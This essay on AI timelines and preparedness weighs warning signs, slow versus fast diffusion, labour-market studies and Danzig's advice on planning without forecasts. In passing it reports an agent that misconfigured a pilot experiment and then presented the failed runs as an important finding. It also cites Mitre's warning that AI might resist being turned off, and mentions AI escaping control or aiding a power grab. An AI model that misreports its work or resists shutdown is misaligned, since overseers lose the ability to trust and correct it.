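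Here is a small invented map for the event "an AI carries out a research programme without help". The last column counts everything further along the arrows, including the event itself.

| Milestone | Leads directly to | Later steps that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering earlier work | Planning; learning on the job | 5 |
| Catching its own mistakes | Planning | 3 |
| Planning over weeks | Running experiments | 2 |
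| Learning on the job | Choosing good questions | 2 |
| Running experiments | The event | 1 |
| Choosing good questions | The event | 1 |
| Winning a new board game | Nothing | 0 |

Memory is the canary on this map, and the board game is a distraction, however many headlines it gets. If each arrow takes at least a year, the event can't come until at least three years after memory. A regulator that needs two years could start when memory arrives, or even when planning does, but would be too late if it waited for an AI that ran experiments. But an AI that ran experiments would convince far more people than one with a good memory.

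Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, suggested his own "canaries", or early signs that AGI is approaching. The post *New article from Oren Etzioni* raised the same problem with them, which is that they help only if there is ample time between these signs and AGI.

Yudkowsky would object that nobody can draw the map. He wrote that knowing which pieces are missing requires a kind of understanding that is unlikely to exist until the puzzle is complete. A map drawn in 2018 by people impressed with AlphaZero could easily have left out learning from human text, and language models would then have bypassed its canaries. The objection is weaker for narrower events, where experts know more about the steps involved. Even an incomplete map can still be useful if the people who drew it have promised to act when a given milestone is reached, because then nobody has to be the first to show alarm.

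### Whether 2026 supplied the warning

In 2017 Yudkowsky imagined sceptics still pointing out, shortly before artificial general intelligence arrived, that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. Language models now hold such conversations and write research papers in mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was as hard to dispute as any AI result could be, since a computer had checked every line. But it didn't settle how much time is left, because the best models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, and a reasonable person could take either the proof or that shortfall as the better guide.

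Yudkowsky was right that no single result would produce agreement about timing, but he was too pessimistic about whether people would overcome their embarrassment at voicing concern. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged at a summit in Britain that AI could cause catastrophic harm. No one had agreed on a date for AGI, but people had become more willing to give such warnings, in roughly the gradual way Grace described. Giving them is much easier than slowing a product down or paying for inspectors. AI's new ability to hack put more pressure on governments and companies in 2026, but they could respond to that without agreeing about AGI.

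Grace also points out that people build fire alarms, deciding in advance how much smoke is too much. Someone who writes a cautious rule years ahead, for others to follow, doesn't look afraid. The nearest equivalents for AI are the thresholds in companies' safety policies, but these work badly as alarms if the company controls both the threshold and the evidence. When METR tried to judge in 2026 whether Anthropic had crossed one, it depended on Anthropic, which had set the threshold, supplied the measurements and kept much of the best evidence from the public.

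## The case that society changes more slowly than AI does

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about which warning signs would appear, but both expected very capable AI to transform the world soon after it arrived. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject that expectation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do it.

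People who hold this view can accept that today's AI foretells far more capable systems, and they expect those systems to change society greatly eventually. But they deny the lead-time claim, at least for most of the economy. If the change has to pass through companies, laws and people's habits, institutions will have years to respond.

### From a method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route from a discovery to its social effects into four stages. The examples in this table come from Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* for a World Bank conference.

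| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Research and experiments |
| Products | An AI code editor | Making the method reliable enough to sell |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | How fast people learn |
| Adaptation | Software that fits each person's needs | Changes to organisations and laws |

A benchmark score belongs to the first stage and, according to the slides, can't show whether a product is useful. The last two stages make up diffusion.

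Safety concerns slow the adoption of a technology wherever mistakes are dangerous. The essay's example is a tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alerts. A hospital that knows this will want to test the next product on its own patients first, however capable the underlying model is.

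Organisations can be slow to change even when safety is a reason to move quickly. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. The guide cites air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

The history of electricity shows why a better machine may change little at first. Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the turn of the century, and took roughly two more decades to reach half. A steam-powered factory had one large engine turning a long shaft, with belts that drove the machines. Owners began by replacing the engine with one large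 motor and keeping the shaft and belts, which gained them little. The big gains came once each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. This required new buildings and differently trained workers.

Most of these limits lie outside the technology, so Narayanan and Kapoor think that even an AI that improves its own design could not remove them. When asked by the *AI 2027* team, they said they expected 2027 to look much like 2025. They found it strange that interest in their essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. Their view had never depended on AI progress stalling, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day would have been evidence for or against it. By that standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not evidence against their position either.

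This also makes the position hard to test. They acknowledge in the guide that many readers find the thesis almost tautological, since hardly anyone disputes that a technology has effects only when people use it. The substantive claim is about speed. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who reviews his own technology predictions every January, thinks it takes "essentially a human lifetime" to deploy a technology widely enough to reshape the world's economy.

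### Work that agents leave unfinished

In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for a person. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

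Hong's November results covered newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. They tended to stick with their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people.

A score of 82% is still a failure if someone has to find and repair the other 18%. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all of them in

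0.95^20 ≈ 36%

of attempts. If the 95% rises to 99%, the result is 82%. A modest improvement can therefore turn a task that no employer would hand over into one that many would. Something like this happened at Epoch, which dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. Epoch now partly automates that step. Only in February, an Epoch researcher had tried to automate his own job, in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, and the AI had failed every task.

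Results on freelance work are lower but have risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, a set of real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. Scale AI, which helped develop the index, reported that the best agent of October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a total of more than $140,000, or about 1.2%, so they were mostly the cheaper ones. Nearly half of the failures were poor work, and about a third were incomplete or unusable files.

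By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached a success rate of 16.1% (Clark 2026, *Import AI 464*). The odds of success had grown about 7.5-fold in nine months. If they grew that much again by April 2027, the success rate would be about 59%, though two measurements are very little to extrapolate from.

Agents also still fail at ordinary computer work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of such work, and took about 40 minutes per task. In one task from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, a woman wants to know whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, but it didn't mention, as a good accountant would have, that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past August 2027.

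*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes how the business professor Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a company that would earn $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a bulletin for equipment sellers. It estimated that the business had a 20 to 40% chance of success. Mollick stopped before the launch. He thought the model probably could not yet run the company alone, but that a few hours of human work a week might be enough for a real attempt.

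These results explain why AI has not yet replaced many office workers. But they support Narayanan and Kapoor less than they seem to, because they show that AI can't yet do the work well enough. An employer who rejects bad work isn't slow to adopt AI. Evidence of how fast society adapts has to come from cases where AI's work is good enough.

### Jobs and productivity

A survey cited by Narayanan and Kapoor found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI in August 2024, but that people used it in only 0.5 to 3.5% of their working hours. Studies of wages and employment have mostly found similarly small effects.

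The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots might affect, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average. The effect on their earnings and recorded hours was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects above 1%. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

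Self-reports like these can be wrong. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but still believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. When METR repeated the experiment with later tools, many programmers avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without AI. This made the measurement unreliable, though METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up by then. The programmers' reluctance to work without AI is also a sign of how much their habits had changed within a year.

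The main evidence of harm to employment concerns the young. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records to compare occupations within the same firms. Since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. Other causes could have contributed, such as higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring. If AI is responsible, employers adapted by not hiring beginners, which is much faster than reorganising a firm.

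National economic figures up to the spring of 2026 showed little sign of an effect from AI. The journalist Derek Thompson sided with Narayanan and Kapoor on the economy in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By their account of his essay, output growth had been average, American unemployment was below 5%, and pay and employment had risen even in some jobs that looked easy to automate.

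All of these studies lag behind the technology. The Danish records end in 2024, when the best models had time horizons well under an hour. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The effects would also start slowly if AI were about to become good enough for employers to accept its work.

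### Where adoption has been fast

According to David, about 3% of American homes had electric light in 1900, 18 years after Edison's station opened. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had 100 million weekly users a year later. OpenAI said at its developer conference in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in all. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled.

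Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that chatbots spread quickly because users already had phones and the internet, and nobody had to reorganize an office to use them. In the table's terms, a billion people have reached early adoption, and the next stage is the slow one.

The AI companies' revenue, which has grown severalfold each year, is better evidence that work is changing, because businesses rarely spend years paying for something they don't use. But that revenue is still small compared with the economy. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, which is about a sixth of 1% of American output and roughly the same as two months earlier.

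Revenue understates the growth in use when prices fall. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling 13-fold a year. If a company's spending triples while the price falls that much, it can buy 39 times as much AI of the old quality. Many customers buy a better model instead.

Software engineers have gone furthest. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved a widely used programming tool of about 535,000 lines to another language in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the AI for GitHub's project cost about $120,000, and that the engineer in charge thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

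Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues were sceptical of another such project. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, they pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, that students often write simple operating systems and post them online, and that Google had not checked whether the agents had copied any of these. Google had also not released the code or the records of the run. They still counted the project among the growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

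The Bun and GitHub projects are harder to dismiss, since the engineers replaced software that people were already using. But these projects had unusual advantages. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, tests could compare the two, and one organisation could approve the change. A hospital replacing its records system also has to retrain nurses and satisfy regulators and insurers.

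Even so, they expose a weak point in the comparison with electricity. An AI agent can write much of the software that connects it to a company's other systems, whereas a motor could not redesign the factory around itself. AI companies still send people to help with this. The 2025 guide mentions engineers whom OpenAI sent to work with the tractor maker John Deere and directly with farmers. If agents take over that job, one barrier to diffusion will shrink as capability grows, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect, though laws, professional licences and distrust will remain.

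### Harm that needs only one user

The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some harms can occur before wide adoption. Suppose one AI user in 100 million wants to use it to do serious damage and is able to (an invented figure). There would be 12 such people among 1.2 billion users, and none of them would need to persuade a manager or reorganise a department.

Kapoor and Narayanan accepted this point in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also from May 2026. They said that their arguments about jobs and about misuse had always been separate. The argument about jobs depends on the speed of diffusion, while the one about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

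They were answering Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but thought that AI's dangers were unpredictable even to its developers, and that they justified extraordinary measures such as banning the sale of some models. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure more extraordinary the more it

- restricts people before there is evidence of harm,
- burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and
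- bypasses the normal process of making law.

They don't rule out such measures, but they want a stronger justification for each of these features. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials undid the restrictions, and the technology went on to secure online banking. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked better because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no comparable bottleneck, so restrictions would delay a dangerous capability by only a few months. Epoch AI's figures support this claim. Mantell and Stewart reported that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, matched the cybersecurity scores of the top closed models from six or seven months earlier.

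Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort into defence. Programmers have had automatic tools for finding security flaws for years, some of them far better than any unaided person. The tools were available to attackers too, but defenders had better access to their own systems and used the tools to find and fix flaws. Against biological attacks, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

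But their own theory of diffusion counts against this remedy. Defenders are mostly organisations, such as schools, hospitals and power companies, and a new defence must go through the same slow stages as any other product. If attackers can use a capability within weeks while a hospital needs two years to adopt the defence, slow diffusion makes the danger worse. In the lead-time condition, misuse makes T short and leaves L long. Kapoor and Narayanan partly concede this. They expect many poorly defended systems to be at real risk, call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming, and blame its slowness for the appeal of drastic measures.

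The harm may still be smaller than the reply suggests, because an attacker often needs more than a capable model. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. In cybersecurity, where AI has removed more of the obstacles, Stewart's October newsletter linked to data showing that incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5 earlier in the year. But a few months without a rise are only weak evidence of safety, because a dozen people could be enough to cause the harm.

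### Economic figures that would separate the two views

Suppose, as a made-up example, that AI could cut the labour needed for a quarter of all work by 40%. The economy would then need 0.25 × 0.4 = 10% less labour for the same output, so output per hour would eventually rise by about 11%. This would add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth if adoption took 20 years, or more than 3.5 points a year if it took three.

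American productivity grew by nearly 3% a year during the computer boom of 1995 to 2005, and by about 1.5% a year in the decade or so that followed. An extra half point on top of that later rate would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. An extra 3.5 points would bring growth to about 5%, well above the rate during the boom, and two years of that would be very hard to reconcile with slow diffusion.

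GDP growth alone could be misleading. Epoch AI's June issue of *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that AI infrastructure accounts for a rising share of it, and a country can build data centres long before its other industries get much use from them. Productivity in the industries that use AI, such as law, finance and administration, would be a better measure.

Two more measures would help. The first is the delay between AI first meeting employers' standard for a task and most employers handing the task over, which should be years if diffusion is slow and months if it is fast. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a system that warns when AI reaches such thresholds. That would show when the delay begins. The second measure is employment in occupations exposed to AI. If AI is replacing people quickly, the decline that Brynjolfsson and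 colleagues found among beginners should spread to experienced workers by about the end of 2028.

Narayanan and Kapoor's answer about 2027 sets the first deadline, because AI takes over AI research that year in the *AI 2027* scenario. Official productivity figures for 2027 will come out in early 2028, but the 2028 figures will be a fairer test because even the fastest firms need time to respond. Slow productivity growth will support Narayanan and Kapoor only if AI can do the work by then and employers are still slow to adopt it. If models still fail tests like Epoch's at the end of 2028, slow growth could just as well mean that the capability forecasts were wrong.

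## The case for preparing without trusting forecasts

Economic figures won't show how fast AI is changing society until about 2028, and a regulator that needs three years to respond can't wait for them. Richard Danzig's *Driving in the Dark* (2011) offers a way to plan without that information. Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told the Pentagon to assume that its long-term predictions would fail and to "prepare to be unprepared".

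Forecasters try to estimate T, the time until a capability arrives, while Danzig would rather shorten L, the time an institution needs to respond. The invented regulator needs 36 months to respond, and the capability is equally likely to arrive in 24 months or 60. Even with a perfect forecast of 24 months, the regulator would be 12 months late. If it could respond in 20 months, it would be ready by either date without having to know which was right.

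### Why planners predict and fail

Danzig's first five propositions explain why planners keep relying on predictions that turn out wrong:

1. People predict by nature, because nobody can reason about what to do without expecting some things to happen.
2. They always want more prediction than anyone can supply. A security adviser who hears that a country will probably build a nuclear weapon immediately asks when, how many and how reliable.
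3. The Pentagon has the habit worse than most. In the 1960s its secretary, Robert McNamara, had it measure most investments against one scenario, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.
4. Nobody can foresee security threats decades ahead, because technology, economies and politics all change at once and affect one another.
5. Planning for several scenarios is better than planning for one, but somebody has to pick them, and what happens may not be among them.

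Danzig relies on the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who put more than 27,000 questions about politics and economics to 284 experts and found few signs that they beat amateurs or simple extrapolation. Danzig also lists surprises, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union and the attacks of 11 September 2001. This list is weaker evidence because it leaves out the predictions that came true. Danzig himself complains of the opposite mistake, that people remember Churchill's warnings about Germany but forget that he misjudged Gallipoli.

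Timing is especially hard to predict. Europeans had discussed the possibility of a great war for decades before 1914, yet the historian Niall Ferguson found no significant drop in bond prices in the weeks after Archduke Franz Ferdinand's assassination. Even investors who knew the danger well did not foresee that war was a month away.

### Five ways to depend less on prediction

The Pentagon designed the Abrams tank to fight Soviet tanks in central Germany and then had to use it in Iraq. It burned more fuel than the local infrastructure could easily supply, and it is too heavy for most bridges in the developing world. McNamara's planners had assumed that a force ready for the Soviet army would be ready for any weaker enemy. Danzig's other five propositions are about how to design a vehicle, or anything else, without knowing where or how people will use it.

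Danzig wants faster decisions. Roadside bombs caused between 50% and 80% of American deaths in Iraq from the summer of 2005 to the spring of 2008. Troops needed MRAPs, armoured vehicles that can survive mines and ambushes, but the Pentagon took more than two years to act on a request for them. Senior officers hoped that wars of this kind would be short and saw little other use for the vehicles. One defender of the delay asked who could have guessed in 2003 what the bombs would be like in 2007. But every major type had appeared by 2004 or 2005, so for most of the delay the Pentagon did not have to predict them. The episode is better evidence that the Pentagon was slow than that the future was unpredictable. Danzig proposes a second purchasing system, set up in advance, that the secretary of defence could switch on in an emergency.

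He also wants officials to delay some decisions. If they choose a vehicle's software late in its development, they will know more about the software and the war.

Factories should be able to switch products quickly. Danzig cites a Pentagon research programme that had shown it could make a million units of vaccine against an unfamiliar virus within 16 weeks. The researchers had prepared a production method that works for many viruses, instead of stockpiling a vaccine against the one they thought most likely.

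Equipment should be adaptable too. The B-52 bomber is "essentially a flying box", and it has carried weapons and flown missions that its designers could not have foreseen. The F-22 fighter, by contrast, does one job very well but would struggle with others.

Biological detectors were Danzig's other main example. In 2011, American detectors sampled the air for a short list of germs, although new techniques were making it possible to disguise a germ or create a new one. The government responded by lengthening the list. Danzig pointed out that an attacker can choose any germ but must make people ill, so he proposed testing people for infection. Police officers and firefighters could give blood as they came off shift, which might reveal an infection days before any symptoms, and location records from their vehicles would show where they had caught it. This approach still relies on a prediction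 that attackers want to make people ill, but that prediction is much less likely to be wrong than one about which germ they will use.

Danzig's last two propositions are to build more equipment for short use, so that newer designs can replace it sooner, and to keep several designs in competition. The Army wanted a 40,000-pound MRAP for Iraq, while the Marines wanted one closer to 16,000 pounds that their helicopters could lift. Afghanistan needed something in between, and the programme was more flexible because the services had disagreed. The equivalent for AI might be short contracts with several developers. All this costs money, since most of the competing designs will lose, and Danzig does not estimate how much.

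### Urgency from a man who distrusts forecasts

In 2025 Danzig applied these ideas to AI in a RAND paper on cybersecurity subtitled *The Fierce Urgency of Now*. He explained the argument in a ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. AI automates both attacks on software and repairs to it. Whoever uses a new model first can fix their own systems before a rival attacks them, or plant hidden weaknesses in the rival's systems, but the advantage lasts only until the rival catches up. Danzig said the Pentagon already knew that AI was important and needed to start acting on it.

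Danzig thinks prediction is hopeless, which is why he wants the government to start preparing now. Most of what he recommends would be useful whatever AI does next: more experts in senior posts, officers with a working knowledge of AI, and closer ties with the companies that build it. People with this experience will cope better with whatever comes.

Danzig's urgency doesn't contradict his advice to put some decisions off. A ministry can delay choosing a particular model, but not hiring people who are able to choose one. In the 1990s Danzig pressed for the vaccination of some troops against anthrax, while some members of the Joint Staff wanted to wait for a single vaccine against every biological threat. The Nobel Prize winner Joshua Lederberg called that a fantasy. Danzig thinks officials who expect AGI to change everything use it as the same kind of excuse for waiting.

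He is less consistent elsewhere. He told ChinaTalk that in less than a decade AI could bring changes as large as those between 1500 and 1700, when markets replaced feudalism. This is the kind of long-range forecast he distrusted in 2011. His advice doesn't depend on that forecast, but it does depend on another, that being first will matter even though he expects rivals to catch up quickly. If hospitals and power companies need two years to install a repair, getting the right model a few months early will protect them very little.

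Teddy Collins, an interviewer who had helped write President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, described a different failure. Officials would agree that AI was a very big deal, then say only that it might speed up some well-defined process by 30% in 18 months. An agency that considers only what AI can do now may prepare for far too little. Danzig agreed that this was a problem. AI advanced so quickly while he was writing the paper that he kept having to change "AI may be capable of this" to "AI already did this".

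Even a correct forecast may not make anyone respond faster. According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), technical specialists had long expected AI to change cybersecurity, but the change was still outpacing society's means of securing its computers.

### A million programmers at the touch of a button

RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd also argue for planning without a date. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a Senate subcommittee what the US government would do if an AI company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. Officials can try to answer this without agreeing on when it will happen. If nobody knows who would take the company's call or who could ask it to delay the release, they have learned something about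 L.

Mitre described five problems that AGI might cause:

- It might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to strike back.
- It might shift the balance of power more gradually, as countries and their armed forces adopt it.
- It might teach people without expertise to make dangerous weapons.
- It might act on its own in ways that nobody intended, and even resist attempts to turn it off.
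- The race to build it might make countries less secure, whether or not anyone succeeds.

The first two problems call for different preparations, and Mitre noted that in military history, adopting a technology well has usually mattered more than inventing it first. Sulmeyer (2026) gives another reason to doubt wonder weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, noting that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. He thinks AI will weaken some causes of this shortfall more than others. A government that prepares only for a sudden decisive weapon could therefore neglect the slower shift, which has more historical precedent.

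Mitre recommends that officials learn what current AI can do, let military operators experiment with it, and write plans for events such as a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) also recommends more war games and tougher infrastructure. Both lists resemble Danzig's, and neither depends on predicting when AGI will arrive.

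*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers 2025), from the Center for a New American Security, the think tank that published *Driving in the Dark*, argues that following such advice would require the US government to be able to see new AI risks, change policy quickly and contain accidents. The government changes policy slowly. A typical federal regulation takes two to three years, and the national plan for cyber incidents went eight years without substantive revision. President Trump ordered an AI plan in January 2025, and it was delivered 180 days later, in July. During that time, the length of software task that AI could complete nearly tripled.

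Egan and colleagues mainly propose doing the slow work in advance. Officials would write "playbooks" that list the powers available for each kind of AI emergency and explain how to keep senior decision-makers informed as risks emerge. For example, developers now share test results with the government voluntarily. Egan and colleagues would keep this arrangement but have a plan for compulsory testing ready in case it breaks down. The government would thus delay the more burdensome decision while making preparations that demand much less, as Danzig recommended.

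They would also give $59.2 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's office for testing AI models. CAISI received between $10 million and $20 million in 2025, and Britain's equivalent was due to receive $88 million in 2026. These sums are small compared with the $32 billion a year that the National Security Commission on AI proposed for research.

### When preparing pays

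All these recommendations depend on a simple calculation. Suppose preparing costs C and would avert a loss of D if the danger arrived, which has probability p. The expected saving is p × D, so preparing pays if

p > C/D

Suppose a response team for power companies costs $50 million and would avert $2 billion of damage from an AI-driven attack (both figures are invented). The team is worth hiring if the chance of an attack is above 50/2,000, or 2.5%. One forecaster may put the chance at 5% and another at 60%, but both should want the team, so the government can hire it without deciding who is right. The government needs a better forecast only when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

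D is the loss that the preparation would avert, which may be much less than the total damage. If a well-funded CAISI could prevent a tenth of the damage from a $10 billion disaster (again invented), D would be $1 billion. CAISI's $59.2 million a year would then pay for itself if the yearly chance of such a disaster were above about 6%.

The rule compares preparing now with never preparing, but an agency can often wait and see. Let r be the probability that the danger proves real, and q the probability that it arrives before an agency that waited a year is ready. Suppose that after a year the agency will know whether the danger is real. Waiting then saves C if it isn't, and costs D if the danger arrives too soon, so it is better to start now if

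q > (1 − r) × C/D

With the response team's figures and an r of 30%, the threshold is 0.7 × 2.5%, or 1.75%. The agency should not wait if a year's delay raises its chance of being caught unready by more than 1.75 percentage points.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, is largely about which preparations can wait. They argue that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. If the century after 1925 had passed ten times as fast, the six and a half years between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic test would have taken about eight months, but parliaments and courts would not have worked ten times faster.

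MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that many problems can wait, because more capable AI may later help people solve them better and with fewer resources. The exceptions are problems that would arrive before that help, such as a small group using AI to seize power. They also want early work on agreements that people will accept only while nobody knows who would gain from breaking them. For example, countries may find it easier to agree to share the resources of outer space before any of them can reach most of it. In these cases q is large, because the chance to act may disappear before AI can help.

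The compressed century is a bold forecast, so Danzig's general distrust of prediction applies to it. If progress takes fifty years instead of ten, a treaty on space is not urgent. But a few lawyers could draft one for very little money, so even a small chance that the forecast is right would justify the work. The same argument holds for many other treaties.

### Preparing for almost anything

If D is large enough, the rule recommends preparing for almost any imaginable danger. In an invented example, a ministry lists 1,000 dangers, each of which would cost $50 million to prepare for and $10 billion if it struck without preparation. The threshold is 0.5%. If each danger has a 1% chance, the ministry should spend $50 billion to prepare for them all, because it can expect to save $100 billion. If the chance is really 0.1%, it can expect to save only $10 billion, and hardly anyone can tell 1%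 from 0.1% for an event that has never happened.

So the rule works badly when the threshold is very low, which is also when it approves almost everything. A ministry with a limited budget can rank preparations by p × D / C and start at the top, but that requires the same doubtful probabilities. Danzig's preference for adaptable equipment is more useful. Testing firefighters' blood costs the same whether the list of possible germs has ten entries or a thousand. Backup power and people trained to restore computer systems also help against many dangers, including some unrelated to AI.

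Planning for the worst case is a poor way to prepare when forecasts can't be trusted. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) sensibly advise leaders to be ready to adapt whether they expect much or little from AI. But McNamara's planners also assumed the worst, and the resulting tanks were poorly suited to Iraq. A government ready for a superintelligence that escapes human control might still have no plan for thousands of hackers using an ordinary model.

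Precursors can help a ministry narrow the list of dangers it prepares for. If a model finds real flaws in software, the ministry has better reason to prepare for AI that can shut down a power grid than for dangers with no evidence behind them, even though the finding doesn't show when AI will be able to do that.

### Preparations that speed up a race

Some preparations make the danger more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disastrous cyberattack, and a new programme would avert a quarter of the damage but alarm a rival enough to raise the chance to 14% (invented figures). The expected loss goes from 10% of the full damage to

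14% × 0.75 = 10.5%

The programme would do harm even if it cost nothing. But if it averted half the damage, the expected loss would fall to 7%, and the programme might be worth having despite the rival's reaction.

Mitre's fifth problem is this kind of instability. He warned that countries' beliefs about AGI could matter as much as its capabilities, so fear of a wonder weapon might provoke an attack even if the weapon would never have worked. In a talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he added that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse.

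Danzig's proposals vary a great deal in how much they might alarm other countries. Hiring more experts into government should not worry them. Hidden weaknesses in a rival's software are meant to deter, but a rival who finds them may mistake them for the start of an attack. Even pure defence can cause alarm, because a country that is safe from retaliation has less reason not to strike first. Danzig acknowledges that competition can lead frightened countries to do bad things. He also worries that after an AI cyberattack nobody may know whether it was deliberate or an accident. For the American side of the problem, he proposes more government control over the companies, which would do little to reassure China. Egan and colleagues suggest talks with adversaries about how to handle AI accidents, a precaution that takes little effort and could keep an accident from turning into a war.

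### Preparations that use up trust

A government that prepares loudly for something that doesn't happen may find that people ignore its next warning. Let F be the cost of that lost trust. It falls due only if the danger doesn't arrive, so preparing pays if p × D > C + (1 − p) × F, which means

p > (C + F) / (D + F)

The effect depends on what the government does, as these invented figures show.

| Preparation | C | D | F | Pays if p is above |
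|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an emergency plan | $2 million | $200 million | 0 | 1% |
| Training a response team | $50 million | $2 billion | $20 million | 3.5% |
| Keeping a new model off the market for six months | $500 million | $2 billion | $500 million | 40% |

A government can write a plan because of a vague worry, but it needs good evidence before it keeps a model off the market. Egan and colleagues take roughly this position. They recall that in 2023 more than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk, called for a pause in training models larger than GPT-4, and they think a pause on such speculative grounds would have deprived the United States of important breakthroughs.

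Advocates of preparing also argue that a disaster can destroy more trust than a false alarm. The United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years after the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, which killed nobody and was followed by Chernobyl in 1986. But American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before 1979, largely because of cost, which weakens the comparison. Still, it is reasonable to fear that one serious AI accident would lead to hasty and badly designed rules, and a plan written beforehand makes that less likely.

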